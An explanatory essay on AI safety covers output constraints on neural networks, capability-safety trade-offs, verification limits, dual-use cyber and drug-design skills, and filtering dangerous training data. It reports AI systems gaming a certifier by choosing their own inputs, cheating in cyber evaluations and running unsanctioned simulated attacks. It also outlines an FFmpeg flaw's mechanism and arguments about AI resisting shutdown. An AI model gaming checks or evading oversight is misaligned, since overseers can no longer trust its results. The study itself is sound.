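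Universality adds no danger of its own for harms that depend on knowledge or skill. Hsu and Lai's random transformer is provably universal through its prompt, but it could describe a poisoning method only if the prompt already contained that method. Nobody has proved that an ordinary chatbot is universal in this way, but it might describe the method in response to a 20-token request if it learned enough about poisons in training.

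## Can a network be universal over safe functions only?

Suppose the last layer of the drug pump's controller clips its output to between 0 and 5 millilitres an hour. If the rest of the network computes z, the last layer returns

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 5)

which is 0 for negative z, 5 for z above 5, and z itself in between. The formula has no parameters, so training can't change it. No setting of the other parameters makes the controller order 6 millilitres an hour.

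The controller can still approximate every continuous function with values between 0 and 5. By the universal approximation theorem, every such function has an ordinary network within ε of it. Clipping changes that network's output only where it is below 0 or above 5, and there it moves the output closer to the target. If the target is 4.9 and the network returns 5.1, the clipped network returns 5.

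Step 3 of Yao's argument relies on universal approximators being able to approximate every function, including harmful ones. The clipped controllers aren't universal in that sense, because none of them gets closer than 1 to the constant function 6. But the only functions they can't approximate are those that break the limit. "Safe" here means that a controller obeys an output constraint. The clipped controllers obey it at every input, including those far from the training data and those designed by an attacker.

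Yao's own standard of safety is stability, and a family of networks can be universal over stable functions too. (This construction is a derivation, not a published reply.) Choose a limit L on the Lipschitz constant, pick any points x₁, x₂, … with any values y₁, y₂, …, and let f(x) be the smallest of the numbers

yᵢ + L·|x − xᵢ|

Each of these numbers changes by at most L times the change in x, so f does too, whatever points and values training selects. If the target h has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, setting each yᵢ to h(xᵢ) gives a function that is never below h and exceeds it by at most 2L times the distance from x to the nearest xᵢ. For x² between 0 and 1, where L is 2, spacing the points 0.01 apart keeps the error within 0.02. A ReLU network can compute f exactly, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and the smaller of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). These functions can't do a task that requires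 abrupt changes in output, so Yao would again have to show that real tasks require such changes.

### Why correcting the output keeps universality

Now suppose the pump delivers two drugs. Neither flow may be negative, and their sum may not exceed 5. The permitted orders form a triangle in the plane, and a final layer replaces any forbidden order with the nearest permitted one.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, prove that this correction preserves universality if the permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The set may change with the input, as when a low pressure reading lowers the permitted flow. The proof is short:

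1. For some input, let n be the network's output, t the target's output, and p the permitted point nearest to n. If n is permitted, then p is n and the layer changes nothing.
2. If n is forbidden, draw a line through p at right angles to the segment from n to p. No permitted point lies on n's side of this line. If one did, the segment from p to that point would also be permitted, and the part of it near p would be closer to n than p is.
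3. The target's output t is permitted, so it lies on the line or beyond it. Unless t is p itself, the triangle with corners n, p and t therefore has an angle of at least 90 degrees at p.
4. The longest side of such a triangle is opposite that angle, so n is further from t than p is.

The layer therefore never increases the error. If an ordinary network is within ε of the target everywhere, the corrected network is too. For example, suppose the network outputs flows of 4 and 3 when the target is 1 and 2. The layer changes them to the nearest permitted flows, 3 and 2, which reduces the distance to the target from about 3.2 to 2.

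Finding the nearest permitted point usually means solving an optimisation problem for every input. Min and Azizan avoid this with a formula for affine constraints, which are limits on weighted sums of the outputs. If two flows may total at most 5, the formula subtracts half the excess from each, so 4 and 3 become 3 and 2. With several limits, the formula may move the output further than necessary, but it increases the error by at most a fixed factor, and a more accurate network can make up for that.

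The formula for several limits assumes that the limits are independent and that there are no more limits than outputs. The two-drug pump has three limits and two outputs, so it violates this assumption. If the network outputs flows of 7 and 1, correcting only the total gives 5.5 and −0.5, which is forbidden because the second flow is negative.

Zhao and colleagues remove the restriction by trying combinations of limits. In its simplest form, their method takes each limit and each pair of limits and finds the order closest to the network's that meets those limits exactly. If the network's order is 7 and 1, this gives six candidates, of which four are permitted: (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 0). The method then picks the permitted candidate closest to the network's order, here (5, 0). Zhao and colleagues prove that this also preserves universality.

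The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 21,699 with 20 limits and five outputs. In one experiment, the constrained network took about 1.3 seconds on 1,000 small optimisation problems, compared with about 0.001 seconds for an ordinary network and about 26 seconds for a conventional solver.

### Permitted sets with gaps

Transformers can also enforce a constraint. In *Universal Approximation Under Constraints Is Possible with Transformers*, Kratsios, Liu and colleagues (2021) use an attention layer that returns a weighted average of fixed points, with weights that depend on the input. If the permitted set is convex and contains all the fixed points, it also contains every weighted average of them, so the output needs no correction. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous function with values in the set, if the set is also closed and bounded.

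The average of two allowed outputs can be forbidden if the set of allowed outputs is not convex. Suppose the pump's motor stalls at low speeds, so the flow must be either 0 or between 2 and 5. The average of 0 and 2 is 1, which is forbidden. A continuous controller can't get from 0 to 2 without passing through 1, so it has to stay at 0 for all readings or stay between 2 and 5 for all of them.

Kratsios and colleagues solve this by using the weights as probabilities. The network picks 0 or 2 at random instead of averaging them, and both choices are permitted. As the reading rises, the probability of choosing 2 can rise smoothly from 0 to 1. The theorem covers any closed and bounded set, convex or not, and guarantees that the random output is close to the target on average. It also covers some targets that jump, if there is a gap between the inputs on either side of the jump.

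### What a constraint costs

The best safe policy can never score higher than the best policy overall, because the overall best is chosen from all policies, including the safe ones. Assuming a best policy exists in each case, the two scores are equal exactly when some best overall policy is safe. The pump's limit of 5 millilitres an hour does no harm if no patient ever needs more than that, but it makes treatment worse for patients who need 7.

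Min and Azizan measured how much safety constraints reduced performance in a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. A network without constraints had an average control cost of 422 (lower is better) but repeatedly broke the safety rules. Their constrained network never broke them, and its cost was 519, 23% higher. The rules required more caution than was needed to avoid the obstacles, so more precise rules might have reduced this difference. A conventional safe controller, which stayed as close as possible to a plan that ignored the obstacles, had a cost of 948.

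In a similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues with three obstacles, the constraint roughly doubled the cost. When they instead added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. Some of the apparent performance loss from a constraint may therefore come from how engineers enforce it.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, explain one reason clipping can hinder training. Clipping turns raw outputs of 8.5 and 12.5 into the same flow of 5. A small change in the raw output doesn't change the result, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust it. Their layer instead picks a point well inside the permitted set, such as 2.5, and pulls every output towards it by an amount that depends on the distance. With one choice of settings, 8.5 becomes 4.94 and 12.5 becomes 4.98. Different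 raw outputs always give different permitted results.

The output of this layer can get arbitrarily close to 5 but never reaches it. Schneider and Kuhn prove that this doesn't lower the best score that policies can approach, as long as the score varies continuously with the output. They also prove that networks with this layer can approximate every continuous function whose values lie in a closed convex set.

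In a test, the layer distributed a taxi fleet across 150 zones of a city, with no zone allowed more than 10% of the fleet. A network without this cap served 84% of the demand. With the cap, the layer and three other methods also served 84%, so the cap did not measurably reduce the demand served. A layer that moved each output to the nearest permitted point enforced the same cap but served only 72%.

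A constraint can even improve a trained network, because training seldom finds the best policy. Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 1.85 for the ordinary network and 0.16 for the constrained one. The limits gave the constrained network information about the curve where it had no training data.

### Does an unsafe agent always achieve more?

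In *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, David Johnston thinks that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves it more fully but unsafely. Johnston expects that someone could define these terms precisely and prove the claim, but does not do so. Johnston recommends doing more research on which AI experiments are unsafe and persuading the people who run them that the trade-off exists.

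The claim can be true without a trade-off, because a trade-off requires some unsafe agent to achieve more than every safe agent. (This objection is also a derivation.) Imagine a controller that gives every patient the ideal flow and also sends their medical records to a thief. It is unsafe, but it treats patients better than any safe controller with imperfect dosing, so almost every safe controller has an unsafe one that outperforms it. However, the same controller would be safe and treat patients just as well if it didn't send the records.

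Whether restricting a network to safe functions lowers its best possible performance depends on the goal. A safe program can sort a list perfectly, so no unsafe program can sort it better. If the goal is to make as much money as possible, ruling out fraud probably lowers the maximum because it removes some ways of making money. The answer also depends on what the score includes. If a hospital judges a pump's controller by how many patients recover, a controller that makes patients collapse loses points for it.

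Johnston could reply that success is never certain, even when sorting a list, so an agent could always make it slightly more likely by seizing spare computers or disabling its off switch. If so, unsafe agents could achieve at least slightly more for nearly every goal. But developers would still need to know how large the difference is. It could be as large as the doubled cost in the robot experiment or too small to measure, as with the taxis.

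One commenter on the post suggests that almost all agents below some level of capability are safe, and that above that level the share of unsafe agents rises with capability. Even if this is right, it is another counting argument, so we can't infer from it how likely developers are to build an unsafe agent.

### When nobody can write the rule

All of these methods require someone to specify the permitted set. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees cover only the specified constraints, and do not establish that those constraints are complete or that the system model is accurate. A flow of 3 millilitres an hour is within the pump's limits but may be the wrong dose for a particular patient. A limit that depends on the pressure reading helps only if the reading is right. If the sensor slips and shows 0.8 when the true value is 0.3, the final layer will permit a dangerous flow.

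Engineers can sometimes turn a rule about results into a limit on outputs. In the vehicle experiment, Min and Azizan did this with a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger. In simplified form, the rule might be that the vehicle's speed towards an obstacle, in metres per second, may not exceed its distance from the obstacle in metres. At 2 metres, the vehicle can approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre, only half a metre per second. It slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the obstacle. To apply the rule, the engineers need equations for how the vehicle responds to each command.

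Nobody has equations like these for how people respond to a text. "Take four tablets now" may be good advice for one drug and fatal for another. Whether a plan does harm depends on who carries it out and what they already have, and each step of a harmful plan may look harmless.

The pharmacy could give its chatbot a final layer that never prints the name of a certain poison, but a customer could still get the poison's description or chemical formula. A stricter rule would let the chatbot choose only from 500 answers that pharmacists have approved. No setting of its parameters could then make it explain how to poison someone, but it could help only with questions the pharmacists had foreseen. It could still choose the wrong answer, because "Yes, you can take these together" is correct for some pairs of medicines and dangerous for others.

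### Checking a network or building a safe one

If the constraint isn't part of the network, someone has to check the network after training. Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test of how programs behave, seems to make this hopeless.

To see why the theorem holds for the pump, suppose a tester could determine, for every pump program, whether it would ever order more than 5 millilitres an hour. For any program P, we could write a pump program that runs P, orders nothing until P finishes, and then orders 6 millilitres an hour. This pump program breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so the tester could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

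A network of fixed size always finishes after a fixed number of steps, so the theorem does not rule out checking it. On a digital computer, one could in principle try every input. But there are about 10^1888 possible images with 784 pixels and 256 shades per pixel, so checking an image recogniser requires a shortcut.

Nobody knows a safety check that is fast in the worst case, because a network, like the policy Yao constructs in *The Alignment Trap*, can encode any logical formula. When inputs are 0 or 1, a network can compute "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1) and "not x" as 1 − x, and these two operations are enough to build every formula. Suppose the controller computes such a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and multiplies the result by 6. It then breaks the limit exactly when the formula is true, so checking the controller means finding out whether any inputs make the formula true,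 which is the satisfiability problem.

If we add the clipping layer to this controller, we know that it never orders more than 5, even if we can't tell whether the formula is ever true. It may be easy to build a network that obeys a rule even when it is very hard to check whether an arbitrary network obeys it. Melo and colleagues made a similar argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and propose building models from parts already proved to be aligned.

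Min and Azizan describe two main types of tools for checking trained networks. Exact verifiers often give the right answer whenever they finish, but have not scaled to networks of practical size. Approximate verifiers never approve a network that breaks the rule being checked, but may fail to approve one that satisfies it. For instance, suppose a network computes 5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The output is always 5, but a verifier that bounds each term separately can show only that it is between 4 and 6, so it can't confirm that the output never exceeds 5.

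*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) builds safety in by combining two networks. A task network is trained for accuracy, and a safe network always gives a permitted output. The system returns the task network's output if it is permitted, and otherwise mixes in just enough of the safe network's output to obey the rule. With a limit of 5 millilitres an hour, if the task network outputs 8 and the safe network outputs 3, the system mixes 40% of the first with 60% of the second to give 5.

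The paper proves that these combinations can approximate every continuous function that obeys the constraints, under conditions on what the two networks can represent. But finding the best safe network is intractable in general, so the paper restricts the safe network to linear functions, for which standard solvers can find one that obeys the constraints at every input.

### A certifier outside the language model

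A language model can also be part of a system with a guarantee if another program decides which of its answers to accept. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) tests this on design problems in five fields, including drone rotors, electrical filters and drug formulations. The model proposes a design, and an ordinary program uses the field's standard equations to check whether it meets the goal. If the design fails, the program reports why and the model can try again. The system can also report that a goal is impossible or that it could not reach an answer.

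Vyas and Stoev wrote 50 goals that were feasible and 25 that were physically impossible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, produced valid designs for 26 of the feasible goals without the certifier and certified designs for 44 with it. Of the other six runs, two timed out, three stalled, and in one the system wrongly declared the goal impossible. Part of the gain presumably came from letting the model revise its designs after feedback.

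The certifier was reliable only if the model could not choose what it checked. One goal was to verify that two stars with masses of 36 and 29 suns had a chirp mass (a quantity that gravitational waves reveal) of 50. The true value is 28.1. When the model could enter the masses itself, it sometimes entered a different pair whose chirp mass was 50, and the certifier approved it. On three goals of this kind, the model got false certificates in 10 of 15 trials.

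Vyas and Stoev then had the certifier take the masses directly from the goal and calculate the chirp mass itself. They found no false certificates in 80 trials with two language models, including trials with high randomness and a deliberate fault in the program. Those trials alone would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%. The guarantee comes from the design, because the model cannot change the fixed quantities or write the result.

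Both authors work at the company Heysuvi Labs and wrote the test goals themselves. They also state that a certificate is only as reliable as the equations behind it. A drug formulation can satisfy the standard theory of how particles clump together and still fail in the laboratory, where forces the theory omits may matter. The certifier also does not assess what a design is for. It can confirm that a drone's rotors will lift a given weight, but the calculation is the same whether the drone carries medicine or a bomb.

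## Do useful skills bring harmful ones with them?

Calculating how much a drone can lift is a dual-use skill, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. If the most useful skills are all dual-use, any very useful system will also be dangerous, regardless of which functions its architecture can approximate.

There are three main arguments that useful skills bring harmful ones with them. Defenders and attackers share some skills, a model that predicts harm can help people cause it, and the planning ability that hard tasks require may serve harmful goals just as well.

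### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The best evidence for shared skills comes from computer security. FFmpeg is a software library that nearly every major video service uses to read video files. In 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that people and automated tests had missed for 16 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw works.

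FFmpeg splits each frame of a video into numbered slices, and a table records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. Blocks that belong to no slice are marked 65,535. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so normally no slice has that number. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice, writes data outside the memory it should use, and crashes.

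A programmer who wants to fix FFmpeg has to know this, and so does an attacker who wants to crash a video service. Their work differs after that, since the programmer might limit the number of slices while the attacker makes the video.

Taking control of a program is usually much harder than crashing it. An exploit is a way to use a flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run one's own code on someone else's computer. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to exploit because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared machine, but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

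*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that show how much work remains once a flaw is known. In ExploitGym, the model gets a description of a flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to build an exploit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks (17%). Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, did so in 15 (less than 2%). Both models had an easier job than real attackers because the testers had switched off some common protections.

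The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code using 21 of them, while no other model with the same supporting software could do so using any of them.

So finding a flaw isn't always most of the work of exploiting it. Repairing a flaw also takes extra skill, because the programmer has to remove it without changing what the program is supposed to do. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), 15% of the repairs that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote for known flaws matched the repairs people had made. The true success rate may be higher, since there are often several correct ways to fix a flaw and the test counted only one as correct.

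The best reply to the argument from shared skill, which these differences suggest, is that a model could be good at finding and repairing flaws but poor at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The reply was correct about Opus 4.6, but the gap between the two skills closed within one generation of models.

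Even a model that only repairs flaws can help attackers, because comparing the repaired program with the original shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench gives the models it tests the official repair along with the flawed program for this reason. Attackers can make the same comparison with any published repair and use what they learn against people who haven't installed it yet.

### Measuring a whole attack

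A real attack on a company involves many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how many steps of such an attack a model can complete alone. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

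AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

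The simulated attack is easier than most real ones because the model starts with access to a network that no one is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that the test doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI also measures the length of task that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for cyber tasks. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software engineering tasks, using results from METR, a non-profit research group. The similar rates are weak evidence that both abilities have the same source, since two abilities can improve at the same rate for different reasons, and only six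 of AISI's cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the cyber trend predicted. Including Mythos Preview in the software trend shortened its doubling time only slightly, to 4 months. Cyber skill may have begun to improve faster than software skill in general, though AISI says its tasks are too short to measure the newest models precisely.

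### Did Anthropic train for these skills?

Developers can avoid attack skills by not training for them if that is the only way the skills appear, but avoiding them is much harder if they come with general improvements in coding.

Anthropic has given different answers for different models. In October 2025, it described Claude's earlier ability to find and exploit flaws as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. For Sonnet 4.5, however, a small team deliberately improved the model's ability to find flaws, repair them, and test simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided training that clearly favours attackers, such as practice in advanced exploitation or writing malicious software.

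Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have its new security skills. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model much better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. The improvements were broad, as Anthropic reports much higher scores than Opus 4.6's on many benchmarks in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks.

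Some of the skill at exploitation may still have come from defensive training, if Anthropic kept training its models to find and repair flaws after Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can't separate the two sources, because that would require training the same model with and without the defensive work.

The results for Sonnet 4.5 have the same problem. On Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges, it solved 76.5% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%. Many such challenges require breaking into something, so a model with extra training in defence had also become much better at attack. But Sonnet 4.5 was also better in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the defensive training.

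The pattern isn't limited to Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* takes AISI's results for GPT-5.5 as a sign that recent gains in cyber skill extend beyond one family of models. OpenAI (2026) classed a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own safety framework.

However, general improvement seems to bring some attack skills with it much more readily than others. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. But in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as the 51% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

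### Reversing a prediction of harm

A second argument starts from systems that predict harm in order to avoid it. Suppose a system gives each candidate design the score

score = usefulness − predicted harm

and recommends the one with the highest score. Candidate A has a usefulness of 5 and a predicted harm of 1, B has 6 and 4, and C has 7 and 9. The scores are 4, 2 and −2, so the system recommends A. If someone changes the minus sign to a plus, the scores become 6, 10 and 16, and the system recommends C, the most harmful. The system needs no new knowledge for this, because it uses the same predictions as before.

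MegaSyn, a drug-design company's software, proposes new molecules. It normally rewards them for acting on a chosen target in the body and penalises them for predicted toxicity. For a 2021 conference on chemical and biological weapons, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues changed the penalty into a reward. The software ran on the company's own server for less than six hours and produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that these included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. The company had worked on drug discovery for years without considering this use.

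Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design methods, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, not that any particular molecule was toxic. The known weapons in the output are some evidence that the search worked, but we can't tell from them how many of the other predictions were right.

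In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that reversing the software was easy and said anyone in the field already knew that. But he thought the results would be of very little use to an attacker. These models can't reliably predict whether a molecule could be made at a reasonable cost, and many promising drugs have failed because they couldn't be. A weapon also needs properties that a toxicity model doesn't predict, and existing weapons are already deadly enough that few people would have a reason to look for new ones.

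How much a list of molecules helps also depends on who has it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes laypeople, small groups with some knowledge and laboratory equipment, and states. Most laypeople couldn't make the molecules, and a state could build its own model. The software would probably make the most difference to small groups, which might be able to make a molecule but not design one.

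### When a prediction is hard to reverse

A predictor on its own only scores the candidates that people give it. If one candidate in a billion is very harmful, someone who tries candidates at random has to score about a billion of them to find a harmful one. MegaSyn did not have to rely on random search because it also contained a generator that proposed new molecules and used their scores to improve them.

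Whether a useful system needs such a generator depends on its job. A system that designs drugs needs one because it has to search for candidates. A pharmacy checking a prescription for dangerous interactions needs only a predictor, because the doctor has already chosen the medicines. Attackers using that predictor would have to supply the search, but this may not be hard if there are few candidates. For example, 2,000 medicines make about two million pairs, which a computer could score quickly.

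The prediction may also be too coarse to help someone cause harm. A smoke alarm detects smoke well enough to save lives, but an arsonist can't use it to find out which fire would do the most damage. Similarly, a model that only has to label things "safe" or "dangerous" may have no information about which of the dangerous things are worst.

Predictions can also be least reliable for the inputs that matter most to an attacker. *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data* describes a model that estimates from genetic sequences whether a virus can infect people. It gives its highest scores to meaningless sequences that repeat a single letter. Someone using it to search for the most dangerous sequence would find one of these, though the model can still be useful for screening real viruses. The paper acknowledges that a tool that could sensibly optimise whole genomes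 would be dual-use.

Part of this problem is purely statistical. Suppose 10,000 candidates all have a true harm of 0, and the predictions have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will typically be nearly 4, even though that candidate is as harmless as the rest. Searching harder for extreme scores therefore makes it more likely that the search picks out errors.

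People who search for the least harmful candidate have the same problem. Drug developers test their candidates in laboratories and then in clinical trials, and attackers would also have to test theirs. Better predictions make both uses easier, so the replies to the MegaSyn experiment may become weaker with time. A model that could judge how to make a molecule cheaply would be very valuable to drug companies, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles that von Csefalvay described.

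### Planning for any goal

The third argument concerns large tasks that nobody knows how to do yet, such as curing a disease. Some AI safety researchers argue that a system capable of such tasks must also be good at pursuing goals in general:

1. People can describe a cure only by its result, because they don't know the steps that lead to it.
2. The work will run into many kinds of obstacles that no one has foreseen. Experiments will fail, equipment will be unavailable, and some of the necessary methods won't exist yet.
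3. The system can't have memorised a response to every obstacle, so it must be able to work out new plans that still lead to the result.
4. A system that does this reliably will behave as if it were pursuing the result, whatever gets in the way.

In this argument, whether a system reaches its goal depends only on the state of the world at the end. If the goal is to cure patients, the system reaches it if the patients end up cured, whether it asked a hospital for its records or stole them.

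The researchers also argue that developers reward systems for their behaviour, and that many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They therefore expect that a system trained this way will probably pursue some goal its developers didn't intend, and will be good at overcoming obstacles, including the people who try to stop it.

The four steps are about capability and the claim about training is about propensity, so they need different evidence. The steps are plausible for tasks that are new and varied. The claim about training depends on which goals training favours, and nobody can determine that by counting the possible goals. A system could also combine a goal with rules about its actions, such as never taking records without permission. The researchers accept that a safe system is possible in principle, but doubt that current training methods would produce one.

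There is some evidence that capable models use methods nobody approved. AISI reported on its blog in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. We would expect this behavior from systems that pursue results persistently. But it doesn't show that the models had hidden goals, because a model that was only trying to complete its assigned task might cheat too.

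*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, considers a proposal to build a very persuasive AI that only talks to politicians. To persuade wary people, the system would need to predict their reactions in detail and plan several steps ahead. MIRI argues that developers can't restrict these abilities to one topic, because they train systems instead of designing each part, and the same internal machinery can work on any problem. It compares this to an AI trained to drive red cars, which could also drive blue ones.

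The comparison assumes that the harmful task needs nothing beyond what the useful task requires. That is true of driving red and blue cars, but not of every pair of related skills. In the security tests, Opus 4.6 could find flaws but was very poor at exploiting them. MIRI could reply that a superhumanly persuasive system would be much more general than Opus 4.6, and that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws soon closed.

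### Narrow systems and separate services

The opposite approach is to build systems without general abilities. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It can't write a letter or plan a crime, yet it has helped biologists so much that two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A system can therefore be useful to science without being able to plan in general.

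MIRI accepts that narrow systems can be safe and interesting, but says it has found none that would stop other developers from building a dangerous superintelligence. If an AI only wrote mathematical proofs, its work would be easy to check, but no one has named a theorem whose proof would stop those developers. MIRI also points out that computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s without much effect on the economy, whereas the more general ChatGPT made people expect large changes. AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the idea that only general systems are useful, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence.

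Narrow systems can also be dual-use. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that language models and biological models such as AlphaFold were at first treated separately by biosecurity researchers, who worried that language models would give novices access to dangerous knowledge and that biological models would extend what experts could do. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents, language models that write and run programs, make this division less clear because they could help people modify biological models or build harmful ones. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether such agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. If they can, keeping a narrow model separate from a general one offers less protection, because people could use the general model to recreate the narrow one.

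In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed doing large tasks with a collection of AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. If the task were to find a cure for a disease, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules, a third predict side effects, and a fourth design a trial. People would decide what to do with each result. No single service would need to pursue the cure through every obstacle.

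This weakens the inference that a hard task requires a single system that pursues goals, because the people who coordinate the services can provide the persistence. But coordination is itself a large part of the work. If an experiment fails for an unexpected reason, someone has to decide which services to use next and what tasks to give them. Doing this by hand could be slow, which would give companies a reason to automate it. The automated coordinator would then need much of the general planning ability that Drexler's approach tries to avoid.

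Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2025, "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions without acting in the world. One part would develop theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system is meant to have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive its users or resist being switched off. It could also estimate the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

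But removing a system's goals changes what it tends to do, and people with harmful goals can still use it. This objection is a derivation. Suppose the Scientist AI can accurately estimate the probability that a plan will kill someone. A murderer could write 1,000 plans, ask about each one, and choose the plan with the highest probability. A simple program could automate this, using another model to write the plans. More accurate estimates would make the system better at blocking harmful actions, but also more useful to the murderer.

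### Which tasks bring the most danger?

Useful tasks differ in what else someone would need to cause harm once a system can do them. For penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own network, they would need almost nothing else, because an attacker does the same work without permission. No improvement in the system's technical skill can separate the permitted use from the attack. An attacker with a system that finds software flaws needs only a little more, since they may still have to build an exploit. Recent models have made that step much easier, at least on targets without strong defences.

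The connection between useful and harmful skills is weaker in drug design, because designing a harmful molecule is still far from making a weapon. It is weaker still for a tool that only checks prescriptions, and almost absent for a system that reads handwritten postcodes or sorts a list. Many profitable uses of machine learning are like these last two.

Large research projects are the hardest to judge, because the argument from planning applies most directly to work that would take many people years, but the AISI simulation takes an expert only about 20 hours. A fair test would give the same long project to a general agent and to a set of separate services directed by people, then compare the results and the harm each arrangement could be made to do. Until someone runs that test, there is little direct evidence for either MIRI's view that such work needs a dangerous system or Drexler's view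 that it doesn't.

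## Can a harmful capability be left out without losing useful ones?

To test whether harmful abilities can be separated from useful ones, developers can build a language model without the harmful ones and measure what else it loses. They can delete text about a dangerous subject before training, or direct what the model learns about the subject into a few parameters and switch those off later. They can also train the model normally and then try to remove the knowledge.

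Many of these experiments use a harmless subject, such as medicine or Spanish, in place of a dangerous one, because the models that researchers can afford to train from scratch are usually too small to have much dangerous capability to measure.

### Deleting text before training

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, they used a small language model to recheck the blocked documents from the final phase and restored the harmless ones. That check used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

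It was hard to measure how much knowledge the models retained, because a model can beat chance on the standard benchmark without that knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

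The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice test, though some safeguards added after training suppressed the answers further. Tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology showed no clear loss. However, the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original benchmark, so the filter removed a modest amount of knowledge.

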